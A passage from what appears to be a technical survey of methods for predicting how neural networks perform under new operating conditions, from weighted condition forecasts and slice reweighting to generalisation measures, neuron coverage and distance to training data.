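Suppose half of the pedestrians appear by day and half at night. If the detector misses 20% by day and 60% at night, the mutual information between light and loss is 0.086. If it misses 40% in both, the mutual information is zero, and light does not help the forecast.

The factor with the highest value comes first. Each later choice is the factor $C^j$ with the highest

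$$I(L;C^j) - \sum_{k \text{ already chosen}} I(C^j;C^k)$$

The subtraction lowers the score of factors that repeat information from those already chosen. For example, time of day adds little once image brightness is on the list. The rule is crude because it subtracts everything two factors share, even if the overlap is unrelated to errors. It can also miss factors that matter only in combination, as rain and darkness might.

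To decide how many factors to keep, O'Brien and colleagues split the test set into random halves 50 times. They computed $g(c)$ on one half and used it to forecast the average loss on the other. They expected the forecast error to fall as factors were added, then to rise as more conditions lacked results. In their pedestrian study, three factors gave the lowest average error, 0.63 points.

That small error is weak evidence that three factors are enough in new conditions. Two random halves contain every condition in almost the same proportions, so the plain average of one half already predicts the other well. With about 11,650 pedestrians in the test set, chance alone would make the recall of two halves differ by about 0.7 points on average. Holding out whole conditions would be a harder test.

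### Forecasting pedestrian detection

For the pedestrian study, O'Brien and colleagues tested an existing detector, Faster R-CNN, on 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection recorded across the United States. They kept three of nine candidate factors: image brightness in ten steps, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and whether the scene was a city street, a residential area or a highway. Combining these gave 60 conditions. Weather did not rank among the top six factors.

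The researchers used another 70,000 images from the same collection for the new conditions. They divided these images by time of day (day or night) and group size (small, or large with at least five people). They forecast recall separately for pedestrians in the road and elsewhere, which made eight forecasts. Observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%. The reported errors were 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and 2 to 5 percentage points for those in it.

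O'Brien's 2022 thesis, *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, adds a simple baseline that predicts the test set's average recall for every condition. Because the observed values were 40 points apart, any single prediction must be wrong by at least 20 points for at least one condition, so the weighted sum was a large improvement.

The study was also a fair test in that neither time of day nor group size was among the three chosen factors, so the forecasts could succeed only if those three captured most of what affected performance. But it was easier than a developer's task, because the researchers got the shares $p(c)$ by counting the labelled pedestrians in the new images, whereas a developer would have to estimate them.

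All the forecasts for pedestrians in the road were too low. The test set contained 11,169 pedestrians outside the road but only 484 in it, so more of the conditions for those in the road had no results and received the worst loss. Underestimating performance is safer than overestimating it, but assigning the worst loss protects only against conditions with no results. If a condition contains one pedestrian and the detector finds them, it enters the sum with a recall of 100%. The 484 pedestrians averaged about 16 per condition, which gives a standard error of 10 percentage points for a condition with 16 pedestrians and a true recall of 80%.

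O'Brien and colleagues identify only one forecast with a significant error, the one for large groups in the road at night. Only one of the 70,000 images fell into that category, so its "observed recall" comes from the people in a single photograph, and the mismatch is poor evidence against the forecast.

### Why the forecast fails across cameras

The weighted sum assumes that the average loss within a condition is the same in testing and in use. If the shares $p(c)$ are correct, the error of the forecast is

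$$\hat L - L = \sum_c p(c)\,\bigl[g(c) - g_{\text{use}}(c)\bigr]$$

where $g_{\text{use}}(c)$ is the true average loss in use. If recall drops by 10 points in every condition, the forecast of recall will be 10 points too high whatever the shares are.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by applying the results from the Berkeley images to two collections made with other cameras. They used 1,031 images from JAAD, taken in North America and Europe, and 3,475 from Cityscapes, taken in 50 German cities. The forecasts were now off by around 10 points, although the one for pedestrians in the road in JAAD was off by only 5. Forecasts were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes, so no single correction would have fixed both.

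Part of the JAAD error may come from the shares of images in each condition, because the researchers labelled the type of scene in only 100 images and assumed it was independent of brightness. This doesn't explain the Cityscapes error, because every scene there is a city street and the researchers measured brightness directly, so recall within the conditions must have changed. The Cityscapes error was also in the dangerous direction, and the worst-loss rule did not prevent it.

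A new camera can change the loss within a condition, for example by changing the mix of cases in it. Suppose the condition "bright city street" contains equal numbers of near pedestrians, of whom the detector finds 90%, and distant ones, of whom it finds 40%, so recall is 65%. With a wider lens, 80% of the pedestrians may look distant, and recall would fall to 50% even though the condition is still "bright city street". Adding apparent distance as a factor would solve this problem.

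The other way is to introduce something the test data never contained, such as a different kind of image noise. Adding "camera" as a factor would then only create an untested condition. In either case, developers can check the assumption by labelling a small sample from the new camera and comparing the results with $g(c)$. With 100 labelled pedestrians and a recall of about 60%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which is just small enough to detect an error of 10 points.

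### Regions of the embedding instead of labelled factors

In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their earlier method does not capture changes of camera. Their alternative keeps the weighted sum but replaces the labelled factors with regions of the network's embedding.

The method fits a decision tree to labelled test images, using up to ten yes-or-no checks on single numbers in the embedding. These checks divide the embedding into regions where the network tends to be right or wrong. For each region, the method records how often each outcome occurred and the range of values that the test images covered. It then passes unlabelled images from the new conditions through the network. An image within a region's recorded range receives that region's success rate, and an image outside it counts as "unknown".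 The method requires a sample from the new conditions and access to the embedding, but it doesn't require a list of factors or estimates of their frequencies.

The new method was tested with three network designs on five outside image collections: two of pedestrians, one of skin lesions and two of animals and objects. It reportedly gave the best forecasts to date in 13 of the 15 cases. In six of those 13, all from the animal and object collections, the older method could not run because the images had no labelled factors. The new method gave better forecasts in seven of the nine cases where both could run.

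Even that result depends on how the unknown images are counted. The new method wins seven of the nine cases if they all count as correct, but only three, with one tie, if they all count as errors. In the six animal cases, where the shift was larger, counting unknown images as errors gave the better forecast every time. The right choice therefore seems to depend on the size of the shift, and a developer would have to choose before seeing any labels.

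It is better to report both figures as a range. For one network on JAAD, the predicted error rate was 10% without the unknown images and 21% with them, and the true rate was 12%. The true rate was within the range in every case except with one network design on the animal images, where the method slightly underestimated the errors. A wide range also indicates that much of the new data lies outside what the test covered.

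### Reweighting by user-defined slices

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, reweight individual test examples instead of averaging within conditions. The user writes "slices", which are yes-or-no descriptions of an input, such as "the photograph is blurry" or "the sentence contains the word *not*". For an input $x$ with slice values $s(x)$, the weight and the estimated accuracy are

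$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s(x))}{p_{\text{old}}(s(x))} \qquad\qquad \hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 1% of the old photographs are blurry and 30% of the new ones are, each old blurry photograph counts 30 times and each sharp one about 0.7 times. When the slices divide the data exactly into conditions, the result equals the weighted sum of O'Brien and colleagues.

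Mandoline instead computes the weights from an unlabelled sample of the new data, and it allows slices that overlap or are sometimes wrong. Ten slices have 1,024 possible combinations, so a small sample can't show reliably how often each one occurs. Mandoline therefore fits a formula with one parameter for each slice and one for each pair of slices that the user marks as related. The user can also state how reliable each slice is. But the method assumes that every combination of the relevant properties in the new data also occurs in the old data, and it has no worst-loss rule for combinations missing from the old data.

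In the blurry-photograph experiment, two networks judged whether a face was male or female. One was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. Mandoline's estimate of accuracy on the new mixture of sharp and blurry images was off by 0.16 percentage points on average, while the unadjusted test accuracy was off by 1.74 points. This was an easy case because the researchers changed only the blur.

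Chen and colleagues also tested a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used labelled sentence pairs from one collection, SNLI, to estimate the accuracy of eight language networks on a more varied one, MNLI. The slices grouped the pairs by each network's answer and how uncertain it was. The average error was 3.6 points and the largest was 5.9, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 without adjustment. Mandoline's estimates also ranked the eight networks fairly well (Kendall rank correlation 0.786), and the only ranking errors were among the top three, whose accuracies were within a point of each other.

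Their most informative experiment is one in which the first slice fails. A third collection, HANS, contains only pairs whose second sentence reuses words from the first. In SNLI, the second sentence almost always follows from the first in such pairs, and only 1.7% are exceptions. In HANS, half are exceptions. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the old data, and then added slices one group at a time:

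| Slices used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Shared words | 16.9 points |
| + signs that the second sentence does not follow | 11.8 points |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 points |
| + the network's uncertainty | 5.9 points |
| + a classifier that separates old data from new | 0.6 points |

With only the first slice, all pairs with shared words count as one condition, even though the mix of answers within it has changed completely. This is the same failure as with the wider lens. The later slices divide the condition more finely, and the error shrinks.

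The final 0.6 points deserve less credit because the classifier could perfectly separate the HANS examples in the old data from the rest, so the weight could shift almost entirely to them. The estimate then nearly amounts to measuring accuracy on a few labelled examples from the new conditions. This is a good idea, but it is no longer a forecast made without such labels.

Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of their estimate. The limit is the sum of three terms, which account for relevant properties whose frequencies change within the slices, mistakes in the stated reliability of the slices, and sampling error. More labelled data from the old conditions reduce only the sampling term, so if the slices omit an important factor, a bigger test set will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

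### Rated task demands for language models

A language model's operating conditions are the tasks that people give it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each task demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual and how long the task is. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a puzzle about which As are Bs might rate 4 for logical reasoning but 0 for understanding other people's minds.

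Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and report good agreement between its ratings and those of people. They then recorded which questions each of 15 language models answered correctly.

Six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, which is too many to average the results within each one. The researchers instead trained a random forest for each language model, which averages the votes of many decision trees to turn the 19 ratings into a probability of success. A forest can produce a forecast even for a combination of ratings absent from its training data, but the forecast is not guaranteed to be good.

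To measure how well the forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones, they used the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly received a higher forecast than one it answered incorrectly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
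|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question also scored 0.84. But it fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks, and a forest that used word embeddings instead of ratings fell to 0.74. Both dropped sharply on unseen benchmarks. Ratings also made the predictor much faster to train. It took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

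The average of the forecasts predicts overall accuracy, and its error cannot exceed the expected calibration error on the same questions. A calibration error of 0.04 therefore means that the predicted accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points, on average over the language models. The error on a particular benchmark could be much larger. An AUROC of 0.75 is also too low to rely on the forecasts for single answers, since the wrong answer gets the higher forecast in a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

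The decline on unseen benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands without examples, and because few questions are hard enough for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, answered 84% correctly. Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage of the combinations would make predictions as accurate as they are on familiar tasks, but this is still a hypothesis. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, so that testing costs less.

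Rated demands have an advantage over a list such as light, weather and road type because the same scales apply to a chemistry question and a legal one, so results from one task can help predict performance on another. But the forecast still depends on questions with the same ratings being equally hard for the model. If a new task is difficult in a way that none of the scales measures, its ratings will resemble those of tasks already tested and the forecast will be too high, as it was for the German streets.

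## Measures computed from the network and its training data alone

Task ratings and lists of conditions describe what a network will encounter, but two networks can perform very differently in the same conditions. Researchers have therefore proposed measures of generalisation that need only the trained network and its training data. Because these measures use no information about the new conditions, each gives a network the same value whether it will work in snow or in fog, so they cannot predict accuracy in a particular condition. At best, they can indicate which of several networks will lose the least accuracy outside its training data.

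### Norms, margins, sharpness and input gradients

A norm measures the size of the weights. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, the most common norm is

$$\|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

so two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Large weights can turn a small difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. A network with small weights computes a smoother function, which should leave it less room to fit the accidents of its training data. Training procedures that penalise large weights can also improve generalisation.

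The margin of a training example is the score of the correct answer $y$ minus the highest score among the other answers:

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

If a network gives a good peach a score of 2 for "good" and 0 for "spoiled", the margin is the correct label's score minus the other score, which is 2. A negative margin means a wrong answer. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) summarises the margins across a training set by their 10th percentile, because a single odd example could determine the minimum. If most margins are large, an input that differs slightly from a training example should still get the right answer.

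Both measures depend on the scale of the weights, which need not affect the network's answers. Doubling the last layer's weights, for example, doubles every score and margin and raises the norm, but leaves the answers the same. Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point about support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Training these machines means finding the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin, so a small norm is a sign that the classes were easy to separate. The small norm doesn't cause the good performance, and it no longer predicts performance if something else changes the norm.

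Sharpness measures how much the loss on the training data rises when the weights change a little. The loss here is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.13 for a probability of 0.88. In the simplest version that Nakai and colleagues use, one takes a small batch $b$ of training examples, finds the direction $u_b$ in which its loss $L_b$ rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ that way:

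$$\text{sharpness} = \text{average over batches of } \bigl[L_b(\theta + \rho u_b) - L_b(\theta)\bigr]$$

Sharpness is how much a small step in a network's weights raises its average loss on the training data. If the step raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.03 in one network and from 0.01 to 0.50 in another, their sharpness is 0.02 and 0.49. The same weights give a slightly different loss on new data, so a network in a wide, flat valley of the loss should still do well, while one in a narrow valley may not. Some bounds on a network's error, called PAC-Bayesian bounds, also use its sensitivity to random changes in the weights.

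The input-gradient norm is the average size of $\nabla_x L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \lesssim \|\nabla_x L(x)\| \, \|\delta\|$$

If the gradient has size 2, a change of size 0.1 to the input can raise the loss by about 0.2. If the gradient has size 20, the same change can raise it by about 2. A noisy photograph is the original plus a change, so this measure has the most direct connection to new operating conditions. But the approximation holds only for small changes, so it is unreliable for conditions such as heavy snow, which alters most of an image.

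### Ranking networks on familiar data

Until 2019, most papers that proposed such measures tried them on only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues then tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks trained on two image collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers). Their main experiment used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise a measure could have done well just by reflecting which networks had trained for longer.

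They compared each measure with the generalisation gap on test data from the same collection. An overall rank correlation can mislead because, by their calculation, a measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would reach 0.36. They therefore also computed the correlation within small groups of networks that differed in just one setting, then averaged over the groups and the settings. The depth-only measure would score 0.11 on this average. Positive values in the table mean that networks with a higher value of the measure had a larger gap, as theory predicts.

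| Measure | Correlation over all networks | Correlation, one setting varied at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, with steps scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
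| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral norm of a layer is the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. A bound built from these norms should be lower for networks that generalise better, but it was higher for them, whichever of the seven settings was varied. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, may be part of the reason, because it usually reduces the generalisation gap but also seems to make the weights grow.

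Sharpness did far better. When only one setting varied, its best version ranked networks about as well as the true generalisation gaps would with a random error of 2 percentage points added. Its correlation was 0.52, which means that it still put about 24% of the pairs of networks in the wrong order.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging and judged each measure by its robust sign-error, which is its highest error in any comparison. They tested 24 of the measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, again trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ten networks per setting from different random starts. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one comparison, so its robust sign-error was 1, worse than a coin flip.

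This is a severe standard, and they chose it because they wanted a theory of generalisation, which should hold everywhere. A developer can use a measure that fails occasionally, and some of the measures did well in a large share of the comparisons, but it is hard to know in advance where they will fail. One PAC-Bayesian measure worked when depth rose from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although a few norm-based bounds rose with more data in some small networks. All the measures struggled to predict the effect of width, partly because the effect was small. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width showed a difference in the generalisation gap larger than chance would explain.

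The results also depend on which networks one compares. When only depth varied on CIFAR-10, no measure that Dziugaite and colleagues tested averaged much better than chance, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, but those in the later one did not. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, found a similar contrast with measures computed from each layer's weights. Some rank correlations with test accuracy and the generalisation gap reached 0.9 or more among networks that differed only in layer size. None exceeded 0.5 among networks built from different types of layer, so these measures are evidently safest for comparing similar networks.

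### Corrupted and perturbed images

All these studies used test data that resembled the training data. Nakai and colleagues tested whether the measures also work when the images change. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 photographs: a simple one with three layers, a deeper one called ResNetV2-32, and Network in Network (NiN), the design on which Jiang and colleagues had based their networks. They varied the training settings to get many networks of each kind and computed 40 measures using only the original data. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the test images, and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually perturbed ones. They wanted to predict the generalisation gap on these altered images.

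They first used the same correlation as Jiang and colleagues, varying one setting at a time. The table shows averages over families of related measures. "Gradients" includes the input-gradient norm and the variation of gradients between batches, and "calibration" includes the expected calibration error, computed on the training data.

| Family | Three-layer network, corrupted | ResNetV2-32, corrupted | NiN, corrupted | NiN, original test images |
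|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Gradients | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Norms and margins | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

For NiN, three families of measures that were useless on the original test images gave some indication of the gap on corrupted ones. A developer who chose measures by how well they worked on familiar data would have rejected them. But most of the correlations are very weak. At a correlation of 0.10, 45% of the pairs are still in the wrong order.

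Even this weak signal comes partly from something that has little to do with corruption, because the gap in accuracy between training and corrupted images includes the ordinary gap between training and test images. Nakai and colleagues removed that part by comparing accuracy on the original and corrupted test images, and the correlations generally fell. For the three-layer network, a version of sharpness that tries several step lengths had a correlation of 0.22 with the ordinary gap but only 0.03 with the loss of accuracy due to corruption.

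They then computed sign-errors separately for each setting. For NiN on corrupted images, many measures were no better than chance when the learning rate varied. These measures were more reliable when weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, varied. A measure might therefore help a developer choose a weight decay but not a learning rate.

The last test was closest to a developer's decision. It used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of candidates, 13 for each type of altered image. The table gives the normalised regret, calculated on the gap.

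| Chosen by | Average normalised regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from starting weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
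| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
| Validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

The top-ranked measure adds random noise to the weights, takes the largest rise in loss over several tries, and multiplies it by the distance the weights moved during training, adjusted for the number of weights. Validation accuracy, the ordinary held-out accuracy that nearly every developer already has, was much better than random choice, and the best measures may be slightly better still. If the gaps in a set ranged from 20 to 40 points, the difference between 0.132 and 0.178 would equal 0.9 points. Norms and margins again did badly, with an average regret of 0.504, clearly worse than picking at random.

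The intervals for the top three measures overlap heavily with the one for validation accuracy, so we cannot conclude that any of them is better. Nakai and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing 26 sets from the original 26, with replacement, and recalculating the average. The measures may still differ, and comparing two of them set by set would be a more sensitive test, because a difficult set can raise the regret of every measure at once. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the sets as unrelated when they share architectures and even trained networks. The top measure also benefits from being selected as the best of 40, some of which will have scored well by luck.

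Another weakness is that Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, which removed about a quarter of the candidates. They did not set this threshold in advance, although it matches the level at which Jiang and colleagues stopped training. Cross-entropy is also one of the measures under test, so the filter limits the range of values over which its usefulness can be assessed. Changing the threshold to 0.005 or 0.020 hardly affected how cross-entropy compared with the calibration measures, but removing the threshold eliminated its small advantage over expected calibration error.

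In an unfiltered pool, the network with the smallest gap can be much less accurate on the altered images than the best network, but here the filter removes most of that risk. When a network gives a wrong answer, it has assigned the correct one a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means errors on at most 1.4% of the training images, so the network with the smallest gap is within 1.4 percentage points of the highest accuracy on the altered images.

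The benchmark covers three modest image networks and synthetic changes to small photographs. Nakai and colleagues do not claim that the ranking of measures would hold for natural shifts, larger datasets or transformers (the architecture behind today's language models).

### Robustness to augmentation

The input gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but one can also make larger changes and observe the network's response. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) is based on the idea that a network that generalises well should give the same answer when an image changes in ways that preserve its content. Developers call such changes augmentations when they use them to enlarge a training set.

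The method takes a sample of training images and alters each one, for example by mirroring it, brightening it, cropping it, erasing a patch or reducing it to outlines. If the network's answer stays the same, the penalty is the change in the probability it gives to that answer. If the answer changes, the penalty is a fixed number that depends on the type of alteration. In the best entry based on this method, that number was 12 for mirroring combined with stronger colours, 6 for mirroring alone and 3 for outlines. Alterations that leave the texture intact generally carry larger penalties, because a good network should handle them easily. A network with a larger total penalty should generalise worse.

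This entry came second in the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition, which scored entries by how much information their predictions gave about the true generalisation gap. It scored 41.8 on the public set of networks and 10.6 on the private one. Aithal and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, so the scores are the only justification for them. The competition concerned the ordinary generalisation gap, so the result is only indirect evidence about new operating conditions.

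Marcu (2023), in *Data Matters*, argues that such predictors rest on poorly founded intuitions and looked successful because the tests were too limited. Distorting an image has side effects that researchers often ignore. Covering part of a photograph with a black square, for instance, hides that part but also adds four sharp edges. If the network then makes a mistake, the cause may be the edges rather than the missing part. Marcu proposes evaluating these predictors on a much wider variety of data.

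An augmentation can change the correct answer. One of the competition's two public image collections, SVHN, contains photographs of digits, and a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3, so it makes little sense to penalise a network for changing its answer. An augmentation can also favour networks that have seen it in training. A network trained on mirrored images will cope with mirroring, but that training does not make it any better at handling images taken in snow.

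The idea is more promising when the distortion imitates the expected conditions, such as darkening for dusk or added noise for a cheaper camera. But developers can then apply the distortion to labelled test images and measure the accuracy directly, without penalties. Consistency between answers is more useful where labels are missing. Researchers who measure it on unlabelled inputs from the new conditions call it neighbourhood invariance.

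### Neuron coverage

A different approach measures how much of the network a set of test inputs exercises. It borrows from ordinary software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. But a neural network runs almost the same lines for every input, so code coverage reveals little about it. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore counted neurons, the units that each compute one number in a layer. A neuron $n$ counts as activated if its output $f(n,x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input $x$:

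$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } f(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

Suppose a network has four neurons. One image gives the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.6, and another gives 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.25, the two images activate the first and last neurons, so coverage is two neurons out of four, or 50%. With a threshold of 0.85, they activate only the first, so coverage is 25%. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images from a standard collection of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

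Unlike coverage of operating conditions, this measure needs no list of factors. But it looks at each neuron separately, much as one could check light, weather and road type one at a time and miss snow at night. Later variants are finer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several that start from the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data:

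- k-multisection coverage divides this range into $k$ sections and counts the share that the test inputs reach.
- Boundary coverage counts how often the test inputs push neurons above or below the range.
- Strong activation coverage counts only the neurons pushed above it.
- Top-k coverage ignores the range and counts the neurons that were among the $k$ most active in their layer at least once.

Other variants examine pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one that checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

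All these figures describe a set of tests, so they can indicate performance only if networks whose tests have high coverage are also more reliable. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether this holds in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods that alter images slightly to cause mistakes. They then retrained each network once per method, with that method's altered images added to the training data, which gave 75 more networks. Across all 100, they compared eight coverage measures with two measures of robustness.

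The rank correlations were limited, and Dong and colleagues concluded that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness. They pointed out that the analogy with software testing is flawed, because programmers use a failed test to find and fix a particular fault, whereas developers usually retrain a network on the failed examples, and nothing guarantees that tests with higher coverage lead to better retraining.

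Their evidence is weaker than the number of networks suggests, because neither robustness measure is observed performance. One is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes. For simple networks, they compute it by multiplying a norm for each layer. This is similar to the spectral bound in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which tended to be higher for networks that generalised better, the opposite of what it should show. The other measure estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer. Coverage may fail to match these measures because the measures themselves are poor. The experiment also tested deliberate attacks, so it provides little direct evidence about fog or a new camera.

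Research on neuron coverage has continued despite this result. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that computes six of the measures, so that developers can judge whether their tests are adequate. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) justifies the approach by comparison with software, where tests that run more of the code are more likely to find faults. This is a reasonable argument for trying unusual inputs, but it gives no way to convert a coverage of 80% into an expected accuracy.

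Boundary coverage may have a more practical use as a warning about new operating conditions. If images from a new camera push many neurons outside their training range, coverage is high because the network is in a state that its training never produced, although a tester would count the same figure as a success. Surprise adequacy, which Dong and colleagues also tested, applies this idea to a single input. One version calculates how far the pattern of neuron outputs for that input lies from the patterns that the training data produced.

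## Distance from one input to the training data

Surprise adequacy is one of many measures that score an input by its distance from the training data. They are all based on the assumption that a network is more reliable close to its training examples than far from them. Chemists call the region in which they trust a model its applicability domain. A system can compute the distance without labels as each input arrives, and can pass doubtful cases to a person instead of answering.

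The score depends on the description of the input, the distance formula, and the threshold between near and far.

### Describing the input

The simplest method is to compare raw inputs, which for photographs means comparing pixel values. This works badly because shifting a photograph of a peach a few pixels to the side changes almost every value, while a new brown spot changes only a few.

Machines and materials usually have better descriptions, such as speed, load and temperature. Chemists describe molecules with fingerprints, which list the fragments each molecule contains. A common similarity measure divides the number of fragments two molecules share by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 8 fragments, another has 7 and they share 6, their similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. The result depends heavily on the choice of fingerprint. *Review of the state of science*, an assessment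 of models that predict toxicity, warns that a fingerprint can overlook subtle differences between very similar molecules.

A third option is to measure distance in the network's embedding, which leaves out differences between inputs that the network doesn't use. This helps when those differences are irrelevant, but it can also make an unfamiliar input appear close to the training data. For example, a network trained on peaches that detects only brown spots may give a spotted tomato almost the same embedding as a spotted peach, even though the training data contains no tomatoes.

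### Measuring the distance

The most common choice is the distance to the nearest training example:

$$d(x) = \min_i \|x - x_i\|$$

The distance to the nearest training example is easy to interpret, but a single stray example can make an otherwise empty region look well covered. Averaging the distance over several neighbours, or counting the examples nearby, reduces this problem.

One can also measure how far an input lies outside the range of the training data. Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, do this for each property $j$, divide by the width of its training range from $\ell_j$ to $h_j$, and combine the results:

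$$d_{\text{range}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\max(\ell_j - x_j,\,0) + \max(x_j - h_j,\,0)}{h_j - \ell_j}\right)^2}$$

In one test, a material is softer and two forces are larger than any in training. The three values lie outside their training ranges by 15.4%, 16.7% and 23.4% of each range's width, so the distance is 0.33. The weakness of this measure is that every input inside the ranges scores zero, even if its combination of values never occurred in training.

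The Mahalanobis distance takes account of which combinations are usual. With $\mu$ for the average training input and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how the properties vary together, it is

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Suppose a machine's speed and load usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. High speed with high load, at (2, 2), has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. High speed with low load, at (2, −2), has a distance of 8.9, although both points have the same Euclidean distance from the average. The formula works best when the data form one cloud. If they form two separate clouds, the average can fall in the empty space between them, where the distance is then zero, so it is better to compute a separate average for each cloud or class.

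Surprise adequacy uses $a(x)$, the list of neuron outputs for input $x$. Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, introduced it in two versions. One estimates how densely the training data surround the input, using a bell-shaped function $K$ that is largest when two lists match:

$$\text{surprise}_1(x) = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\bigl(a(x) - a(x_i)\bigr)\right)$$

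The other compares two distances:

$$\text{surprise}_2(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_A)\|}{\|a(x_A) - a(x_B)\|}$$

Here $x_A$ is the nearest training input with the same answer as $x$, and $x_B$ is the training input nearest to $x_A$ with a different answer. If $x$ is 2 units from $x_A$, and $x_B$ is 4 units from $x_A$, the surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If $x_B$ is only 1 unit from $x_A$, the surprise is 2/1 = 2, because the same distance matters more near a boundary between classes.

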